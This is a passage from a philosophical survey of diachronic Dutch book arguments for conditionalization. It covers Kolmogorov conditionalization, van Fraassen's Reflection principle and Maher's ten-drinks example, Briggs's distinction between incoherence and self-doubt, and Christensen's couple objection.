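Rescorla extends both theorems to such cases by using Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability. Instead of defining a conditional credence for each distance separately, Kolmogorov's theory places a condition on the whole set. Take any range of distances, such as 2 to 3 kilometres. The agent's planned credences in A, averaged over that range and weighted by the prior probabilities, must agree with the prior credence that A is true and the distance lies in the range:

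P(A and G) = ∫_G P(A given x) dP(x), for every range G

Kolmogorov conditionalization is the policy of updating by credences that satisfy this condition. Rescorla proves that a rule is exploitable if and only if it violates the condition. For a finite partition whose members all have positive probability, the condition reduces to the ordinary formula. Otherwise it allows more than one rule, because an agent can change the planned response to any single distance without affecting the averages.

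This freedom can allow an agent to ignore what it learns. Suppose an agent will learn exactly where a random point falls on a line. If we describe the agent's information using countable sets of points instead of intervals, every such set has probability zero, and a plan to leave all credences unchanged satisfies Kolmogorov's condition. The agent would learn where the point is and still have zero credence that it is there. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, argue that agents with such plans are exploitable, and they prove a Dutch book theorem and its converse for a revised rule that avoids the problem.

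Rescorla (2023) replies in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that their definition of a Dutch book includes losses that the bettor might be unable to detect, and so might never collect. Rescorla also argues that the extreme cases have little bearing on scientific practice. When the evidence is the value of a measured quantity, the planned credences respect the evidence except on a set of values with probability zero.

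The same article proves a theorem and a converse for evidence that may be false and may have a prior probability of zero. The theorem covers only rules that keep the agent certain of what they have just become certain of, since nobody could follow a rule that did otherwise. In some mathematically unusual situations no such rule exists, so an agent cannot follow Kolmogorov's condition. Abandoning the condition would not help, because rules that violate it face the same conflict in these situations.

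## Three objections: foresight, Reflection and Christensen's couple

The best-known objections to the argument concern what exploitability shows about an agent, so they bear on the premise that ideally rational agents are never exploitable. They do not dispute Skyrms's or Lewis's mathematics.

### Refusing the first bets

Isaac Levi objected in 1987 that an agent who sees a Dutch strategy coming will refuse to take part. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) developed the objection by treating the agent's situation as a sequence of choices. Maher was discussing Reflection, but the point also applies to Lewis's argument. The doctor's rule, for example, sets the credence in the disease to 0.6 after a positive test, when conditionalization requires 0.8. The doctor can predict that, after a positive test, they will sell the bettor a $1 bet on the disease for 60 cents. Accepting today's three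 bets therefore means losing 10 cents for certain. Declining them seems to cost nothing, so a doctor who thinks ahead declines, although each bet looks fair on its own.

Maher compares this to a tax. Suppose someone thinks rain is as likely as not but turns down an even bet on it, because they would owe tax on their winnings and could not deduct their losses. Their refusal is consistent with a credence of 0.5, because the tax makes the bet worse than even. For the doctor, the sale that will follow a positive test has the same effect as the tax.

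Skyrms replied in 1993 that this reveals no mistake in the theorem, which concerns an agent who posts fair prices and honours them. But Skyrms also considered a stricter definition of a Dutch strategy, under which the bettor must disclose the whole plan and the agent may decline today's bets, and Lewis's strategy still works under that definition.

The objection assumes that a bettor who is turned away today will offer no more bets. In Lewis's strategy, however, the bettor offers 60 cents for the bet on the disease after any positive test. A doctor who declined today's bets will still accept that offer, because the doctor will then consider it fair. By the doctor's present credences, that planned sale has an expected loss of 10 cents, which equals the certain loss from accepting today's bets. If the bettor pays a premium of 2 cents on each trade, the doctor should prefer to accept today's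 bets, because the certain loss falls to between 2 and 4 cents, while declining has an expected loss of 9 cents.

The reply is weak unless the bettor has a reason to come back. A bettor who started with the same credences as the doctor and conditionalizes has one, because after a positive test they value the bet at 80 cents and can buy it for 60. Skyrms also considers an agent who chooses an updating rule knowing that they will face such a bettor. The agent expects to lose nothing by choosing conditionalization, since the two then always agree on prices, but expects a loss from every other rule.

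Foresight therefore doesn't protect the doctor. A doctor who declines today's bets still has an expected loss, though no longer a guaranteed one, and will come out 60 cents ahead if the test is positive and the patient is healthy. The reply also assumes that the doctor cannot resolve today to refuse the later offer and stick to it.

Skyrms agreed with Levi and Maher that the argument does not require coherence in all circumstances. Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to convince him that it was safe to sail towards them. He could have made that change of mind fit conditionalization by becoming certain beforehand that sailing would be safe if he heard the song. Skyrms says the argument does not imply that he should have done so. Raising the earlier credence would itself have needed justification.

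### Reflection and the ten drinks

Ulysses distrusted his own future opinions. A principle that van Fraassen named Reflection forbids such distrust. It requires that

P(H given P_new(H) = r) = r

where P_new is the agent's credence at some later time. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's credence in rain will be 0.9, for example, then on that supposition today's credence in rain should be 0.9 too. In 1984 van Fraassen constructed a Dutch strategy against anyone who violates the principle. It is Lewis's strategy with "my credence in H will be r" in place of the test result.

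Maher's example shows why many philosophers find Reflection implausible. An agent is sure now that they could not drive safely after ten drinks. They think it 50% likely that they will have ten drinks tonight, and they know that the drinks, and nothing else, would make them certain that they could drive safely. Reflection requires their current credence that they could drive safely, conditional on their later being certain of it, to be 1, but it is 0.

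A bettor can exploit the difference. In the table, "can drive" means that the agent could drive safely after ten drinks.

| Transaction | Drinks, can drive | Drinks, cannot drive | No drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell $1 if drinks and can drive, for $0 | −$1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy $1 if drinks, for $0.50 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Buy $1 if can drive, for $1 (only after drinks) | $0 | −$1.00 | no purchase |
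| **Total** | **−$0.50** | **−$0.50** | **−$0.50** |

The agent loses 50 cents on a $1 bet whatever happens, yet their distrust is reasonable. If they were certain they would have the ten drinks, perhaps because someone would force them to, Reflection would require them to be certain now that they could drive safely afterwards.

Maher also imagines a drug that makes people certain how a coin will land, without giving them any information about it. A bettor offers $1 for a correct guess and charges $2 for a wrong one. An agent who obeys Reflection must think that whatever the drug makes them believe will be true, and should therefore take the drug to win the dollar. A sensible agent would expect to guess no better than before.

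The drinker's loss is consistent with the converse theorem, which applies only to agents who conditionalize. If the agent conditionalized on having had ten drinks, their credence that they could drive safely would stay at 0, but they expect it to rise to 1. The bettor exploits this departure from conditionalization, which the sober agent foresees but does not approve of.

Maher thinks the strategy fails because the agent would foresee the loss and refuse the first bets. But Skyrms's reply applies here too. The bettor can wait for the drinks to take effect and then sell the agent the $1 bet for $1. The agent's sober credence that this purchase will lose a dollar is 50%, so refusing the first bets leads to an expected loss of 50 cents. If the agent's distrust is reasonable, as it seems to be, then either some Dutch strategies do not reveal irrationality or the guarantee of a loss depends on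 an assumption that we should reject.

### Defending or limiting Reflection

Van Fraassen defended Reflection in 1984 by treating credences as commitments. Someone who says "I promise to marry you, but I might not" undermines their own promise, and van Fraassen thought that people who distrust their future credences do something similar. Maher answers that the drinker expects to make a foolish commitment later, not to break one. The drinker is like someone who says now that agreeing to marry a certain person would be a mistake.

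Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, keeps a more general version of the principle but no longer bases it on Dutch books, which rest on a model of decision-making that may be too simple. The new version requires an agent's current opinion to lie within the range of opinions that the agent might come to have. Van Fraassen imagines a weather forecaster who, in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain, but whose procedures are certain to bring the figure below 20% by morning. Something is clearly wrong with those procedures, whether or not anyone bets. The example is persuasive because the forecaster, unlike the sober drinker, stands behind the later opinion as well as the current one.

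Green and Hitchcock (1994) defend Reflection in *Reflections on reflection* as a description of a mildly idealized agent called Rational Joe. Joe may make mistakes in weighing evidence, but expects to overestimate it as much as to underestimate it, so Joe's expected future credence matches the present one. Briggs (2009) points out in *Distorted Reflection* that people often have good reason to expect errors in one direction, and that it is hard to see how acknowledging this could be wrong.

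Briggs instead limits the principle. An agent who is certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence should obey Reflection. This follows from the laws of probability, if the agent also knows their own credences perfectly and the possible evidence forms a partition. Other agents should correct for the error they expect:

P(H given P_new(H) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that conditionalizing on true evidence would give. For the drinker, r is 1 and D is 1, so the right credence is 0. In another of Briggs's examples, adapted from Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, but you know that the magician will convince you of a result whether or not he knows it. Your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95, because there is a 0.9 chance that the magician knows and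 a 0.05 chance of a lucky guess, so D is 0.05.

### Two kinds of Dutch book

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt to explain why the Dutch strategy against Reflection should not count when Lewis's does. Believing both A and not-A is incoherent because the two beliefs cannot both be true, whereas believing that one holds both is a form of self-doubt, which is consistent and may be correct. Self-doubt can also lead to a Dutch book at a single time, for example against an agent who suspects that their credences break the addition law, so the distinction does not simply separate bets made at one time from bets made over time.

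Briggs's suppositional test is meant to distinguish incoherence from self-doubt. It evaluates the bets that the agent's actual credences support in every possible situation, including those where the agent would have had different credences. If the bets lose in all of them, the agent is incoherent. Suppose the agent in Maher's example does not drink. Their actual credences then support only the first two bets, which lose 50 cents. But if they had drunk and been unable to drive, those two bets would have won 50 cents. The test therefore classifies the violation of Reflection as self-doubt.

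Applying Briggs's test to the doctor in the same way, however, gives an unwelcome result. If the medical test is negative, the doctor makes only the first three bets and loses 10 cents, but those bets would have won 30 cents had the medical test been positive and the patient ill. Briggs avoids this by following Lewis in assuming that the agent cannot mistake the evidence, and then considering only situations in which what the agent learned is true. A doctor who learns that the medical test is negative loses in all of those situations. Briggs's test thus distinguishes the two cases by holding the doctor's evidence fixed while letting the drinker's future credence vary. Briggs lets the drinker's credence vary because it determines both which bets the drinker will accept and which bets about that credence will pay, and the test is meant to separate these two roles.

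Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test is too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Mahtani concludes that we cannot justify accepting some of these arguments and rejecting others, so we should reject them all, including Lewis's. The later *Dutch Books Coherence and Logical Consistency* proposes a different account of Dutch books and leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds. On this account, as Rescorla describes it, a genuine Dutch book must produce a loss however we reinterpret the non-logical words in the sentences that describe the bets. Van Fraassen's strategy does not meet this requirement, because it depends on what "credence" means. Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, whose meaning is already settled, so reinterpreting the words changes the bet.

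### Reflection without perfect self-knowledge

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla uses the converse theorem to separate Reflection from conditionalization. Van Fraassen's bettor has to know whether the agent's new credence is r, because the final bet depends on it. In Maher's example, suppose the agent drinks and becomes certain that they can drive, but the bettor wrongly believes that this has not happened. The bettor then does not offer the final bet, and the agent wins 50 cents if they in fact cannot drive.

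It would be fair to give the bettor perfect knowledge of the agent's credences only if the agent had the same knowledge, and Rescorla argues that people don't know their own credences perfectly. For example, a defence lawyer may be confident that a client is guilty while sincerely believing that they have no such confidence. Rescorla therefore uses a setting that allows false evidence, in which the agent and the bettor become certain of the same proposition but may both be wrong. Skyrms's theorem extends to that setting, so a conditionalizer is safe from a Dutch book there whether or not they obey Reflection.

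In Lewis's original setting, an agent who violates Reflection cannot always conditionalize. Suppose their credence in H is 0.4, conditional on their new credence in H being 0.9. If they learn that their new credence is 0.9 and conditionalize, their new credence becomes 0.4, which makes what they learned false. Lewis's setting does not allow false evidence, so the agent must use some other rule. Once false evidence is possible, the agent can conditionalize, ending up with a credence of 0.4 and a mistaken belief about it. They then refuse to buy a bet on H at van Fraassen's price of 90 cents.

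The first bets would still make money if the agent's credence rose to 0.9 and H was false. The agent is not certain that they will conditionalize, so they regard that outcome as possible and the loss as not guaranteed. An agent who does not conditionalize can still be exploited even when the evidence may be false. The drinker's problem therefore lies in how drinking will change their credences, rather than in their sober distrust.

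This solution requires giving up perfect self-knowledge, which may be a serious drawback in an argument about ideal agents. Rescorla says that rationality does not require people to know their own credences, but allows that it may require this of highly idealized beings. Van Fraassen's strategy still works against an agent who violates Reflection if everyone is certain that the agent and the bettor will know the agent's new credences. Rescorla considers agents who in fact know their credences but are not certain that they do, and argues that they do not face a sure loss in the relevant sense. Similarly, someone who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet may accept a bet that they are different. The bet is bound to lose, but as far as that person can tell, it could win.

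### Christensen's couple

Christensen objected in 1991 that a guaranteed loss over time need not be a sign of irrationality. Suppose one member of a couple has credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow and the other has credence 0.6. A bettor can sell the first a $1 bet on rain for 80 cents and buy the same bet from the second for 60 cents. Together the couple lose 20 cents whatever the weather, but neither need be irrational, since they may have seen different forecasts. If two people's credences may differ, it is unclear why one person's credences on Monday and Tuesday should fit together. Someone who believed A on Monday and not-A on Tuesday may have changed their mind.

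Briggs replies that one person's earlier and later beliefs should fit together better than two strangers' beliefs do, because inference and planning depend on it. This seems right, and it suggests that people should avoid policies that look senseless by their current standards. But we need a further argument to show that the right kind of fit is conditionalization. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, accepts the comparison between Dutch strategies and disagreements but draws the opposite conclusion. Miller argues that Dutch books, Dutch strategies and disagreements between peers all require what computer scientists call a Byzantine failure, an uncorrected fault that gives a system arbitrary values. On this view, we have no principled reason to count only ordinary Dutch books against an agent's rationality. But someone who finds the couple's disagreement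 harmless can reasonably refuse to treat it as a fault.

Skyrms answers that the theorem tests a strategy held on Monday, rather than comparing Monday's credences with Tuesday's. The doctor's strategy contains both conflicting prices, 80 cents and 60 cents, whereas neither member of the couple has a strategy that contains both of theirs.

In *Coherence*, Skyrms adds that the guaranteed loss is only a symptom of a deeper inconsistency, the doctor's commitment to two prices for the same conditional bet. Following Ramsey, Skyrms treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device, so it does not matter whether the doctor ever meets one.

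Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, responds that having an updating rule is different from setting a price for conditional bets today. Suppose that hearing that a friend was trying to quit smoking would make someone strongly believe that the friend would succeed, because of the emotional effect of the news. They are disposed to change their credence in this way, but they do not endorse the disposition. Today they may have no inclination to bet heavily on the friend's success, even on the condition that the friend tries to quit.

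Armendt's version of Skyrms's reply avoids this example by requiring a commitment to the rule, not just a disposition. Christensen then borrows a case from Maher in which a superior being offers someone eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. The person might sensibly commit to taking a drug that produces the belief, without wanting to bet today on flying pigs. Christensen accepts that commitments to more ordinary rules usually come with the matching prices, but denies that the commitment consists in having those prices. Similarly, a person's degree of belief normally affects which bets they will accept, but is not itself a willingness to bet.

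The reply from Skyrms and Armendt is strongest for an agent who regards the planned credence as the right response to the evidence. A doctor who thinks today that a positive test would justify a credence of 0.6, but also values the called-off bet at 80 cents, is valuing the same bet in two different ways, which the couple do not do. The reply does not work for people who merely predict how they will react, such as the drinker or the smoker's friend, because they do not accept the later price today.

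Even where the reply works, it supports a requirement on agents' commitments, which Levi distinguished from a requirement on how their credences actually change. Christensen notes that Armendt's version supports only the first requirement. An agent could satisfy that requirement on Monday by planning to conditionalize, and then abandon the plan on Tuesday.
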